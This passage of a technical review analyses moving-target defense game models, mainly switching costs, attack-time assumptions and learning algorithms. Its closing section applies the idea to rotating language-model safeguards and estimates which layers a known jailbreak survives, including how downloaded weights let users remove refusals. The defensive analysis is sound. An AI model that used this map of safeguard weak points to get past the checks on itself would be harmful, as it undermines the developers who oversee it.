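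When switching has no cost, the shortest period is best. As the weight w on switching cost increases, the best periods lengthen, and from about w = 0.3 every policy uses a period of 2.6 time units for every configuration. For weights between 0.2 and 0.9, the Markov policy switches only between the two PostgreSQL configurations. From 0.9 it stays in (Python, PostgreSQL) and updates the system every 2.6 time units.

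The period of 2.6 is the longest one on the grid. With a limit of 10, the answer would almost certainly have been 10. This follows from the earlier condition for a worthwhile change, m < L/λ. For a vulnerability with an exploitability score of 8 and a loss of 5 per unit of time, forcing the attacker to start again saves at most 5/8, or about 0.63, while an update costs 2w even if the configuration stays the same. Once w passes 0.31, no update is worthwhile, and the defender should wait as long as possible. A period of 2.6 is 21 times the mean attack time for this vulnerability, so an attacker with a working exploit holds the system for 95% of the period.

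Li and colleagues justify the upper limit by saying that the attacker would otherwise break in eventually and keep control. That is true, but it does not show that the defender should prevent it. The model is meant to be used to determine whether the protection is worth the switching cost, and the limit forces the defender to keep switching even when it is not.

The limit also determines when the defender stops moving. With turns of length 1, the defender stopped at a weight between 0.3 and 0.4. Periods 2.6 times as long reduce the cost of moving per unit of time by the same factor, so the new threshold should be between 0.78 and 1.04, which is consistent with the reported value of 0.9. With a limit of 10, the defender would have kept moving up to a weight of 3 or 4, beyond the range tested in the experiment.

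So the data do not identify a best switching frequency. The best period depends on the weight w, and it covers the whole allowed range, from shortest to longest, before w reaches about 0.3. Nobody has measured w for this application, and a weight of 0.1 is no easier to defend than a weight of 1.

Choosing the period helped the two simpler policies much more than the Markov policy. Using all four configurations equally costs an average of 7.25w per change for moves and updates. At w = 2.5, this is 18.1 per unit of time with turns of length 1 and 7.0 with periods of 2.6. The Markov policy had less to gain because, as Li and colleagues explain, it could already move less by staying in the same configuration more often. Staying also added little cost because the update cost in the experiment was small.

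They also attribute part of their lead at low weights to the longer periods that the Markov policy assigns to some configurations, such as (PHP, MySQL). This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which the best policy leaves (PHP, MySQL) early and never returns, so the period assigned to it can affect only the start of the game.

### Short-sighted attackers

In both models, the attacker maximizes the gain from the current period and ignores later ones. This is argued to involve no loss of realism, because the attacker's choice today does not affect its later opportunities. The attacker already knows the defender's fixed policy and learns each configuration in any case, and a successful attack does not change what the defender does next. An attacker that does best in every period therefore also does best in the long run.

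The argument is correct under these assumptions, but it fails if the attacker retains knowledge. If an exploit takes 20 days to develop and the defender changes the configuration every day, an attacker who keeps the unfinished work would accept weeks without gain to finish it, which a short-sighted attacker never does.

A patient attacker would also choose different targets. They might work on a configuration that is unlikely to come up tomorrow but that the defender uses often over the year, or on a bug that several configurations share. Li and colleagues suggest studying attackers with bounded rationality, who do not always find the best response. Such attackers would be weaker than the one in the model, while an attacker with a memory would be stronger.

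### Known attack times

Both models also assume that the defender knows the distribution of attack times. Li and Zheng justify this as typical in security games. The 2020 paper treats the lists of attacks and their time distributions as known to both sides, and adds that the defender may have some prior knowledge of how common each attacker type is. Neither argument explains where a defender would get these numbers, particularly for undiscovered attacks.

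Errors in these numbers matter more for deciding whether to change configurations at all than for deciding how often. As with a single configuration, a rough estimate is enough to set the period if changing is clearly worthwhile. But with a loss of 1 a day and a switching cost of 6, a defender who believes that attacks take 10 days on average will keep changing configurations, when it would be cheaper never to change if they really take 5.

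Li and colleagues leave the case of an unknown distribution of attacker types to future work. Li and Zheng later addressed this case in *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks* with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Here each task is a different attacker, so the defender no longer needs to know in advance which one it will face.

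## Bayesian Stackelberg Markov games: several attacker types and learnt policies

In Li and colleagues' model, the defender has to know every loss, gain and attack time before calculating a policy. Sengupta and Kambhampati instead let the defender learn the losses and gains by trial and error in a simulator. Their model, the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, is a multi-stage Stackelberg game with states and several possible attacker types. An attack can also change the game's state, which is impossible in the transition-table models of Feng and colleagues and of Li and colleagues.

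### The elements of the game

The table lists the elements of the game and their values for the web application with four configurations, which comes from Sengupta and colleagues.

| Element | Meaning | Web application |
|---|---|---|
| Players | one defender and several attacker types | the defender, a script kiddie, a database hacker and a mainstream hacker |
| States | the situations the game can be in | the four configurations, each equally likely at the start |
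| Type probabilities | the chance of meeting each attacker type in a given state | 15%, 35% and 50% in every state |
| Actions | what each player can do in a given state | the defender picks any configuration, including the current one; the attackers have 34, 269 and 48 attacks |
| Transitions | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the configuration the defender picks always runs next |
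| Rewards | what each player gains or loses on a turn | vulnerability scores, less the switching cost for the defender |
| Discount factor β | the weight of the next turn relative to this one | 0.8 for every player |

Suppose the server is running (PHP, MySQL) and the simulator draws the mainstream hacker. The defender picks (Python, MySQL), at a switching cost of 2. The hacker knows the defender's probabilities but not this choice, and tries a MySQL exploit with an impact score of 6. The exploit works, so the defender's reward is −6 − 2 = −8, and the next turn starts from (Python, MySQL).

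The simulator draws a new attacker type every turn, with the same probabilities regardless of earlier turns. The model therefore describes a population of attackers better than one persistent intruder. Sengupta and Kambhampati suggest that a defender facing real attackers should update the type probabilities after each attack. They train against simulated attackers because the training requires far more attacks than a defender could gather in practice.

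### Why each attacker type has one best attack in each state

The defender's policy is a set of probabilities for each state. Once the defender commits to it, each attacker type faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every attack has a known expected gain and known chances of leading to each next state. A mix of attacks is worth the weighted average of their separate values, so it cannot be better than the best attack in it. Each type therefore has a deterministic best response, with one attack for each state. The same argument does not apply to the defender, because its probabilities influence which attacks the attackers choose.

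In the web application, as in Li and colleagues' model, even a patient attacker only needs to consider the current turn, because attackers can't influence which configuration runs next. Their lack of influence also affects whether the defender can find a good policy by solving one state at a time.

### The learning algorithm

Sengupta and Kambhampati call their algorithm Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning. A Q-value is an estimate of a player's total discounted reward from a pair of actions in a given state, if both players follow their current policies afterwards. The algorithm keeps a table of Q-values for each attacker type and a matching table for the defender against that type. Each turn of training has five steps:

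1. The simulator draws an attacker type.
2. Both players choose actions from their current policies, or occasionally at random so that they also try other actions.
3. The simulator returns both rewards and the next state.
4. Each player's Q-value for that pair of actions moves part of the way towards the reward plus β times the value of the next state.
5. The algorithm solves a one-stage Bayesian Stackelberg game with the Q-values as payoffs, which gives the state a new policy and new values.

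Here is one update with invented numbers, for two configurations, A and B, and a single attacker type. The server is running A, and the attacker has one exploit for A and another for B. Each cell gives the defender's Q-value, then the attacker's.

| Defender's choice | Exploit for A | Exploit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −8, 4 | −3, 1 |
| Move to B | −4, 1 | −7, 4 |

The defender's best commitment is to make each choice half the time. Both exploits are then worth 2.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie in the defender's favor by using the exploit for B. This gives the defender a value of −5.

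On this turn, the defender happens to stay in A and the attacker tries the exploit for A. The simulator returns a reward of −6 to the defender and 5 to the attacker. The server is still in A, so with β = 0.8 the defender's target is −6 + 0.8 × (−5) = −10 and the attacker's is 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 7. If the learning rate is 0.5, each Q-value moves halfway to its target, the defender's from −8 to −9 and the attacker's from 4 to 5.5.

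The algorithm then solves the one-stage game again. The attacker is now indifferent when the defender stays in A with probability 0.4, which gives the defender a value of −5.4. A defender who kept the old probability of 0.5 would expect −6.5, because the attacker would switch to the exploit for A.

The new policy depends entirely on the change in the attacker's Q-value. If only the defender's Q-value had changed, the best probability would still be 0.5. The algorithm therefore needs data on what attackers gain, which a simulator can supply but a real attack would rarely provide.

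With several attacker types, the algorithm has to solve the game for all of them after every turn, even though only one type attacked, because a change in the defender's probabilities can lead the other types to change their attacks. This one-stage problem is NP-hard, but Sengupta and Kambhampati report that a mixed-integer program solves it within a second, even with more than 300 attacks.

### Switching costs as deductions or as failed switches

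In the main experiment, the simulator deducts the switching cost from the defender's reward. An appendix describes an alternative in which the system abandons a switch if it starts to lose too many packets or respond too slowly, and the server stays in its current configuration. The simulator represents this by making switches with higher costs more likely to fail, and it doesn't deduct the switching cost from the reward.

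These two versions can have opposite effects on how often the defender tries to switch. In the earlier case with two configurations, the defender loses 1 when the attacker guesses correctly. If the model deducts an amount for each switch, the defender should switch half the time when that amount is less than 1 and never when it is more. The next table shows the best policy when switches can fail, assuming the attacker faces whichever configuration ends up running.

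| Chance that a switch fails | Defender tries to switch | Server switches | Attacker guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of turns | 50% of turns | 50% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 80% |

A defender can make up for failures by trying more often, so a failure rate of up to 50% does no harm here. This version suits a service that rejects switches under heavy load. It cannot represent a switch that succeeds but causes an hour of downtime, which would give the defender a reason to switch less often.

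### Results for the web application

Sengupta and Kambhampati compared their algorithm with several other policies over six trials. The chance of trying another action at random started at 10% and fell to 5%.

| Policy | How it chooses | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | every configuration equally likely | 84 seconds |
| Fixed policy of Sengupta and colleagues | the same probabilities in every state | 84 seconds |
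| Bandit-based learner | favors choices that have worked well so far | 225 seconds |
| Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning | solves a Stackelberg game after every turn | 151 seconds |
| Bayesian Nash Q-learning | looks for an equilibrium in which neither side commits first | over 3,600 seconds |

Nash learning was too slow to include in the comparison. The fixed policy uses only two of the four states, so its trials started in one of those. They are presumably the two PostgreSQL configurations, as in the original game.

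| State | Against uniform random | Against the bandit-based learner | Against the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two states the fixed policy uses | better | better | better |
| The other two states | better | about the same | no comparison |

In one state, the bandit-based learner did worse than uniform randomization because it does not account for attackers who know its policy and respond to it. When one configuration earns good rewards, the learner uses it more often, the attackers target it, and its rewards fall. The learner then switches to another configuration, and the attackers follow. A defender with two configurations who always chooses the current favorite with 90% probability can lose 90% of the time, but would lose only 50% of the time by choosing with a coin toss.

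The size of the learnt policy's lead is harder to accept. Sengupta and Kambhampati report that its reward is close to zero, the highest possible, in the two states that the fixed policy uses. But in the original game, even the policy with the lowest attack loss lost 3.25 per turn, or about 16 in total with a discount factor of 0.8. Taking the current configuration into account cannot reduce the attack loss, because the attackers know the probabilities for every state. It can only reduce switching costs, which are just 1 per turn for the fixed policy when the cost weight w is 1.

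The simulator may use a different scale for rewards, or the simulated attackers may not yet have found their best attacks. With four states, four choices for the defender and 351 attacks, there are 5,616 combinations to learn. Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute a drop in rewards around the seventieth episode (a short run of turns from a new starting state) to two attacker types discovering powerful attacks in one trial. A real attacker would not need to discover these attacks, since they all come from a public database.

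They also tested the version with failed switches, leaving out the fixed policy. The learnt policy again did better than uniform randomization, and it beat the bandit-based learner in three of the four states.

An independent test was less favorable. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, trained the algorithm on the same web application and ran it for 1,000 turns against several kinds of attacker. No policy was clearly the best, and the fixed policy did poorly because it switched about 500 times.

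Viswanathan and colleagues then generated 20 larger problems, with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 vulnerabilities. The fixed policy clearly did better on these than Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning, and they attribute this to the learning method's slow convergence. They had trained it for only 50 episodes of ten turns because each turn required solving another mixed-integer program. With 15 configurations and 650 vulnerabilities, 500 turns cover well under 1% of the combinations, so the test is weak evidence of how good the learnt policy would be after full training. The test does show that full training quickly becomes impractical as the number of configurations grows.

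### Choosing which attacks to watch for

The second experiment concerns intrusion-detection systems, which monitor a network or a machine for signs of an attack. Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues (2018), in *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats*, point out that running every detection system in a cloud network is too expensive. The defender can keep changing which ones are active, so that the attacker does not know which attacks the defender would notice.

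Sengupta and Kambhampati use a later version of this game, whose four states describe how far the attacker has got. The attacker starts with ordinary user access to a directory server and wins by gaining administrator access to a file server. On each turn, the defender activates at most one detection system, and the attacker tries an exploit. If the defender detects the exploit, the defender's reward depends on how much effort the exploit took. If not, the attacker gains the exploit's base score and moves to a new state. Some detection systems also use network bandwidth, and others use memory or processor time.

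There is only one attacker type here, which made Nash learning fast enough to include. Over ten trials of 100 episodes, the Stackelberg learner did better than uniform randomization and the bandit-based learner in at least one of the three states before the attacker wins. The bandit-based learner's rewards were consistently low in two of those states. Nash learning did slightly worse than the Stackelberg learner in one state and about as well in the others. Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute the difference to the game's several Nash equilibria, which can lead the learner away from the best one.

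### The length of a turn

The main limitation for deciding how often to switch is that every turn has the same length, so the defender can influence the frequency only by choosing to stay. If turns last a day and the policy stays with probability 0.8, each configuration lasts five days on average, but a fifth last only one day and about a ninth last more than ten. In FlipIt, such irregular gaps waste moves unless the attacker can find out when the defender last moved.

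A defender could switch at regular intervals by including the age of the configuration in the state. With ages of up to ten days, the web application would have 40 states instead of four, and the algorithm would have ten times as many Q-values to learn. Even then, the model could not determine how long a turn should be, because each turn includes exactly one attack, as in Feng and colleagues' model.

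### Whether the learning converges

Sengupta and Kambhampati state in Proposition 1 that their algorithm converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game. Their proof relies on the claim that each round of updates is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to the same answer from any starting point.

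But a tiny change in an attacker's Q-values can greatly change the defender's value. Suppose two attacks both gain the attacker 5 whatever the defender does, but the defender loses 1 from one and 9 from the other. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor, so the defender's value is −1. If the attacker's estimate for the more harmful attack rises to 5.01, the defender's value drops to −9. With a discount factor of 0.8, a contraction would shrink the 0.01 difference in Q-values to at most 0.008 after one update, but here it grows to 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The proof doesn't cover such cases because it uses the same attacker response for both sets of Q-values.

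The proof also assumes that the defender needs only a stationary policy, one whose probabilities depend only on the current state. For this, Sengupta and Kambhampati cite *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, in which Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) originally claimed to prove that such policies are sufficient. In a corrected version of the paper, Vorobeychik and Singh mark the theorem as false and give a counterexample suggested by Vincent Conitzer.

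In this counterexample, the follower can gain a tiny amount on the first turn by doing the leader great harm. On the second turn, the leader can punish the follower without losing anything. Under a stationary policy, the leader punishes with the same probability whatever the follower did, so the follower has no reason to avoid harming the leader. If the leader punishes only after being harmed, the follower does no harm and the leader loses nothing. The harm can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much worse the best stationary policy can be than this one.

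Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) show in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* that a defender may have no stationary policy that is best from every starting state, and that value iteration may fail to find one when it exists. In one of their examples, the follower can gain 1 per turn by staying in state 2, while the leader wants the follower to move to state 1, which the game never leaves. The leader can bring this about by promising the follower 1 per turn in state 1, but then loses 2 per turn there. A leader who starts in state 2 and discounts the future heavily should make this promise, but a leader who starts in state 1 should not.

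| Leader's discount factor | Stationary policy that is best from both states | Solving one state at a time |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/5 | does not exist | has a solution |
| between 1/5 and 1/3 | exists | has a different solution |
| above 1/3 | exists | has no solution, and value iteration goes round in a cycle |

With a discount factor of 1/4, the best stationary policy is worth 2/3 to a leader who starts in state 2, while value iteration, which solves one state at a time, gives 0. The best policy makes staying in state 2 worthless to the follower, so the follower leaves. Value iteration does not find this policy because it holds the follower's future value fixed when computing the leader's policy.

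This example is also a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, with a single attacker type. When both players have a discount factor of 0.8, as in the experiments, the learning algorithm has no solution to converge to. Proposition 1 therefore does not hold in general. In another example from Bucarey and colleagues, the state-by-state problem has a solution, which is the best stationary policy, but value iteration may not reach it.

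More accurate Q-values would not solve the problem. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) prove that recalculating the leader's choice on a single turn can produce a policy that is not an equilibrium, even when the calculation uses the follower's correct long-term values. Their method tracks every situation that the follower's possible responses could have led to, and finds a policy within any chosen margin of the best one. They also prove that finding the best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-hard.

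### Which games avoid the problem

Bucarey and colleagues prove that if the follower ignores future rewards, or if only the leader's actions affect the next state, a best stationary policy exists and value iteration finds it. The web application meets the second condition, even when switches can fail, because no attack affects which configuration runs next. Their proof covers a single follower, but here it extends to several attacker types. Each type's best attack depends only on the defender's probabilities for the current turn, so the defender faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

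The web application therefore has a good stationary policy, which a defender who knows the payoffs can calculate. The learning algorithm may well find it too, given enough training, but the published proof does not show that it will.

A policy with memory could still do better. In Conitzer's counterexample, too, the follower doesn't affect the next state, and the leader does better by remembering what the follower did. But a defender can only punish attacks they notice, and in most of these models the defender has no reliable sign of a break-in. Remembering only the server's own past configurations would not help, since attackers don't affect them.

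Zero-sum games also avoid the problem. If two attacks gain the attacker the same amount, the defender loses the same amount from either, so it does not matter how the attacker breaks a tie. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that value iteration is a contraction in such games and converges to a unique value. However, a game with switching costs is zero-sum only if the attacker gains whatever the defender loses by switching, as Tsodikovich and colleagues assume.

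The intrusion-detection game meets none of these conditions. An undetected exploit changes the state, the attacker cares about future rewards, and the defender's running costs do not benefit the attacker. The algorithm may still work well in this game, but the ten trials are the only evidence that it does.

Letting the attacker retain knowledge in the web application example would cause the same difficulty. The state would have to record which configurations the attacker has broken, giving 64 states instead of four. Attacks would then change the state, and a patient attacker would plan ahead. The defender would also need to know which configurations were broken, because both players in this model can always see the current state.

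## Where the costs and attack times come from

The web-application experiments take their losses, gains and attack times from vulnerability scores, and their switching costs from experts' ratings. None of these figures is in hours or dollars, so the results can show how policies compare on a test problem, but not how many hours a defender should keep a configuration.

### Severity scores as losses and attack times

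Sengupta and colleagues count a flaw's impact score once per successful attack, while Li and colleagues count it for every unit of time that the attacker holds the system. Both treat a score of 8 as twice as harmful as a score of 4. They also give a flaw in MySQL the same cost for a bank as for a hobby site, because the score doesn't depend on who runs the software.

Researchers have turned the exploitability score into three different quantities. Sengupta and colleagues use it to represent the skill an attacker needs. Li and colleagues use it as the rate of an exponentially distributed attack time, so an attacker has a 95% chance of exploiting a flaw with a score of 3 within one unit of time. Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling*, divide the score by ten to get the chance that an attack succeeds, which would be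 30% for the same flaw.

It is also unclear how random the attack times were in Li and colleagues' experiment. They write that they drew 1,000 samples for each vulnerability and used the average as the attack time. An average of 1,000 samples is close to the mean, so if they did exactly that, each attack took a practically fixed time of at least 0.1. A defender who switched every 0.1 time units, the shortest period allowed, would then have stopped almost every attack. If attack times were exponential, an attacker who targeted the right configuration through a flaw with a score of 8 would still hold the system 31% of the time against the same defender.

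Later studies have reused the experts' switching costs. Bose and colleagues, for example, multiply the original table by ten. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the cost could represent how many components differ between two configurations, and assume that a defender can determine it while testing the system. But the number of differing components doesn't determine how long a switch takes, since one component can take a day to migrate and three others a minute.

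### What the cost weight hides

The weight w has to convert points on the experts' scale into points on the vulnerability database's scale, and its value also depends on the length of a time unit.

For the earlier web server, a change costs $1,000 and an hour of compromise costs $500. If the change has a rating of 2, and the attacker exploits a flaw with an impact score of 6 and an exploitability score of 8, one point of switching cost is worth $500 and one point of impact is worth $83 an hour. The weight w is the value of a switching-cost point divided by the value of an impact point, after converting the impact value to the chosen unit of time. The best periods below come from the formula for a single configuration.

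| Unit of time | Cost weight w | Mean attack time | Best period | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 6 | 7.5 minutes | never change | $500 |
| day | 0.25 | 3 hours | 6.9 hours | $449 |
| week | 0.036 | 21 hours | 10.8 hours | $202 |

The server, the flaw and the scores are the same in every row, and the database doesn't show which row is right. Changing configurations is worthwhile only if m is below L/λ. If attacks take 21 hours on average, L/λ is $10,500 and the defender should change about twice a day. If they take 7.5 minutes, L/λ is $62.50 and the defender should never change.

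With these costs, failing to switch when it would help is a more expensive mistake than switching when it doesn't. A defender who never changes when attacks take 21 hours pays about $300 an hour more than necessary. When attacks take only 7.5 minutes, changing every 10.8 hours costs about $90 an hour more than never changing. A defender who can't tell which case applies therefore has some reason to keep switching.

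A defender who knows m and L can rule out some schedules without knowing the attack time. Switching more often than once every m/L, or two hours here, costs more in switching alone than a permanent compromise would. If attack times are exponential, the best switching period is never shorter than about 3.35 × m/L, or 6.7 hours here. A defender can estimate m and L from its own business, which is much easier than estimating how long an unknown attacker will need.

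An assumed cost can also determine which kind of defense looks best. *Enforcing Optimal Moving Target Defense Policies* (Zheng and Siami Namin, 2019) models a system that may be running normally, targeted, exploited or breached. In each state, the defender can wait, use a moving-target defense or reset the system. When the system is being exploited, the moving-target defense is best if its cost is up to 27.5% of the total reward, but a reset is best if the moving-target defense costs 30%. Zheng and Siami Namin assumed all the costs and probabilities in this simulation. A defender with only a rough idea of the cost may not know which of the two to choose.

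### The cost of reconfiguring a running system

The cost of switching configurations is easier to measure than the time an attack takes. *Performance Modeling of Moving Target Defenses* (Connell, Menascé and Albanese, 2017) examines how reconfiguration affects the users of a service. In its model, a group of identical machines takes requests from a single queue, and each machine runs for a random time before going offline to be reconfigured.

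Let r be the rate at which a running machine starts a reconfiguration, and S the average time this takes. The machine runs for 1/r on average and is then offline for S, so the share of time for which it is available is

A = (1/r) / (1/r + S) = 1/(1 + rS).

A machine that runs for three minutes and takes one minute to reconfigure is available 75% of the time, however many other machines there are.

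A Markov chain gives the probability of each number of machines being available. A second chain tracks the requests being served or waiting, and gives the average response time. In the main example, 10 requests arrive every second and each takes half a second to serve, which keeps five machines busy on average. The queue therefore tends to grow whenever five or fewer machines are available.

Connell and colleagues tested the model on 20 virtual machines. Each reconfiguration replaced a machine with a fresh copy that had a new network address. The last column of the table is calculated directly from the model's availability figures.

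| Average running time | Availability in the model | Measured availability | Implied reconfiguration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 70% | 69% | 87 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 47% | 47% | 114 seconds |
| 50 seconds | 25% | 25% | 148 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 13% | 12% | 164 seconds |

The model predicts availability with errors below 10% at every rate tested. But it takes the reconfiguration time as an input, and that time nearly doubled as reconfigurations became more frequent, probably because the machines shared hardware. The models in the earlier sections all treat the cost of a given change as fixed, so they would underestimate the cost of frequent changes on this system.

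The switching cost also depends on spare capacity. When each machine ran for 200 seconds on average, enough machines were almost always available, and users would hardly have noticed the changes. When the average was 67 seconds, more than five machines were still available on average, but five or fewer were available 22.5% of the time. Requests then piled up, and response times stayed high for a while even after machines came back.

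Connell and colleagues choose the fastest reconfiguration rate that keeps enough machines available at least 90% of the time and the average response time below 0.75 seconds. If a reconfiguration takes 60 seconds, that rate is 0.023 per second, so each machine runs for an average of 43.5 seconds between reconfigurations. By the formula above, the machines are offline 58% of the time, so the defender's 20 machines do the work of about eight.

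The benefit of this schedule still depends on an assumed attack. If an attacker needs at most 100 seconds to learn enough about a machine, and the chance of success rises steadily over that time, the chance is 43.5% after 43.5 seconds. Connell and colleagues also try a curve that rises mostly at the end, which puts the chance at 43.5 seconds close to zero. But the formula for this curve contains e^(t − 100), with t in seconds, and gives 25% if the same times are in minutes. Also, 43.5 seconds is only the average running time. If running times are exponential, as in their Markov chain, about 10% of them exceed 100 seconds, which is long enough for the attack to succeed on either curve.

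### A cost taken from published times

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Optimal Multi-Target Defense Strategies in Programmable Networking* (Kassem, Rifà-Pous and Garcia-Alfaro, 2026) bases its switching cost on times reported by other researchers. In its model, a central controller moves resources, such as databases, between network nodes. The paper sets the cost of a move at 1/4, because average server downtime is about 10 minutes and configuring a server takes at least 40.

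This ratio uses real times, but it compares downtime with configuration work and involves no attack. The model multiplies the ratio by the amount of movement and adds the result to the expected number of resources on the node that the attacker chooses. A cost of 1/4 therefore makes one unit of movement count as much as a quarter of an exposed resource, and the two times cannot justify that equivalence.

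The strategy reduces movement while keeping the resources evenly spread. With five resources and three nodes, moving everything at random puts an average of 5/3 resources on each node. Kassem and colleagues get the same average by leaving one resource in place permanently and keeping each of the other four at its main node 5/6 of the time. This works if the attacker cares only about the number of resources on a node. An attacker looking for one database could find it much more easily than if everything moved at random, and would always find the resource that never moves.

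In simulations with 10 nodes, the strategy cost about 10% less than one published alternative and 20% less than another. Kassem and colleagues describe the setting as optimistic because it assumes the defender knows the parameters accurately. The number of moves is an input to the model, so the results can't show how often to move.

### Learning from attacks as they happen

Viswanathan and colleagues let the defender learn from each attack, so they don't need to estimate losses in advance. Their first algorithm, FPL-MTD, adapts the "follow the perturbed leader" method. It keeps an estimate of the average reward from each configuration. On each turn, it subtracts a small random amount and the switching cost from every estimate, then picks the configuration with the highest result. On 0.7% of turns, it picks one at random instead.

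The defender sees only the reward of the configuration in use, so the algorithm gives more weight to rewards from configurations it rarely picks. If a configuration has a 10% chance of being picked, the algorithm multiplies its reward by about ten. It estimates this factor by repeating its random choice in simulation until the same configuration comes up again, which takes ten attempts on average.

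FPL-MTD considers only the next turn. Suppose the current configuration loses 0.5 per turn, another loses 0.2, and the switching cost is 0.4. Switching would give a lower total loss over two turns, but the algorithm compares a loss of 0.5 with a total of 0.6 and usually stays.

The second algorithm, FPL-MaxMin, also requires a list of each configuration's vulnerabilities and the frequency of each attacker type. After every turn, the defender observes who attacked and which vulnerability they tried. The algorithm then values each configuration by the worst vulnerability for each attacker type. The defender can also use these estimates to choose what to repair. In the web application, fixing five of the nearly 300 vulnerabilities reduced the defender's total cost by 43%.

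On the 20 larger problems described earlier, both algorithms did about as well as Sengupta and colleagues' fixed policy, which requires knowing all the payoffs in advance. Viswanathan and colleagues measure performance as the improvement over picking configurations uniformly at random. Against attackers who respond to the defender's past choices, FPL-MTD's improvement was 72% to 412% larger than that of three other learning methods that start with equally little information.

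But these problems may be a poor test of moving-target defense. According to the paper's appendix, each vulnerability has only a 1% chance of being absent from a configuration. With 15 configurations, 86% of the vulnerabilities would then affect all of them, and an attacker could use the same exploit whatever the defender did. A good policy would mostly save switching costs. The appendix may contain a misprint, with 1% meant to be the chance that a vulnerability is present, since Viswanathan and colleagues say they designed the problems so that the best solution would switch between several configurations.

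Bose and colleagues address the short-sightedness of FPL-MTD with a Markov decision process that takes future turns into account, with a discount factor of 0.9. The process is "factored", meaning it describes a configuration by separate variables, such as its language and database. The defender also keeps a running estimate of which attacker types are active. For each type, configuration and switch, it keeps a score that halves every turn and rises by 1 after a successful attack. It divides each score by that type's success rate, since a type that rarely succeeds must attack more often to reach the same score, then scales the results to add up to 1.

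For example, suppose the server stays in (PHP, PostgreSQL). A database hacker, whose success rate there is 65%, has just broken in, and a mainstream hacker, whose rate is 36%, broke in two turns earlier. Dividing each hacker's score by their success rate gives 1/0.65 = 1.54 and 0.25/0.36 = 0.69, so the estimated shares are 69% and 31%. Halving the scores each turn lets the defender react quickly, but one recent attack can outweigh all earlier ones.

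In the main test, an unknown attacker type made up 90% of attacks during the middle third of 1,000 turns. This attacker could not harm the (Python, PostgreSQL) configuration, and the new method switched to that configuration sooner than the others did. The new method's average reward was 13% higher than that of FPL-MTD and 56% higher than that of uniform random choice. In a simulated network with two nodes, it outperformed FPL-MTD by 18%.

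The size of these percentages means little, because every turn's reward includes a constant of 200. If one method earns 170 and another 150, the first has a 13% higher reward, but its costs are 40% lower (30 against 50). A larger constant would make the same improvement a smaller percentage of the reward.

Neither approach can guarantee good results against an attacker who adapts. Bose and colleagues prove this with an attacker who picks one configuration and causes damage on every later turn, but only if the defender starts in that configuration. With four configurations, the defender must start in at least one of them with a probability of at least 25%. If the attacker picks that one, the defender's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of turns, while a defender who started in another configuration and stayed there would have lost nothing.

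Both approaches also require the defender to detect attacks. With FPL-MTD, the defender has to observe the loss on every turn. With Bose and colleagues' method, the defender has to observe whether each attack succeeded and how much damage it did. Bose and colleagues suggest using software that monitors unusual behavior, and leave tests on real systems to future work. But most of the earlier models assume a stealthy intruder, and a defender who could reliably detect break-ins would have less need to change configurations on a schedule. If some break-ins go undetected, the algorithms record them as turns without loss and learn to prefer the configurations where intruders are hardest to detect.

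## What can be rotated in a language model's safeguards, and what it costs

The game models in the earlier sections rely on an assumed attack time. For language models, developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute have measured it using red-teamers, people paid to try to get past a model's safeguards. To rotate those safeguards, a developer would also need to know how quickly it can replace each part and whether existing jailbreaks would still work afterwards. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new way past the safeguards for each request.

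### The parts of a safeguard stack

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by where they act. Some filter the user's prompt, and others add safety instructions to the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Developers can also fine-tune the model to refuse, control how it produces each word, or filter the finished response.

Deployed systems combine several safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI lists three layers for its GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers that check conversations, and offline detection of misuse. Some classifiers are separate language models that read the text, and others are linear probes, very small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations.

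The times in this table are rough estimates based on the work involved, not measurements.

| Part | What replacing it takes | Time before testing | Does a known jailbreak survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | new text | minutes | usually |
| Decision thresholds | new numbers | minutes | yes, unless the new setting is strict enough |
| Linear probe | a short training run | hours | not known |
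| Separate classifiers | new training data and fine-tuning | days or weeks | less often if the new design is different |
| Refusal training | retraining or replacing the model | weeks or months | sometimes |
| Account monitoring | tighter limits on a suspicious account | minutes | yes, from another account |

A developer can rotate safeguards only if it hosts the model. Once people can download the weights, they can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can no longer patch anything, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

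### Changes that take minutes

A new system prompt is easy to deploy but seems to stop few jailbreaks. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) tried four families of published attacks on three models, with and without a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the attacks succeeded 29% of the time without the prompt and 26% with it. Switching from one safety prompt to another would probably make even less difference than adding the first one.

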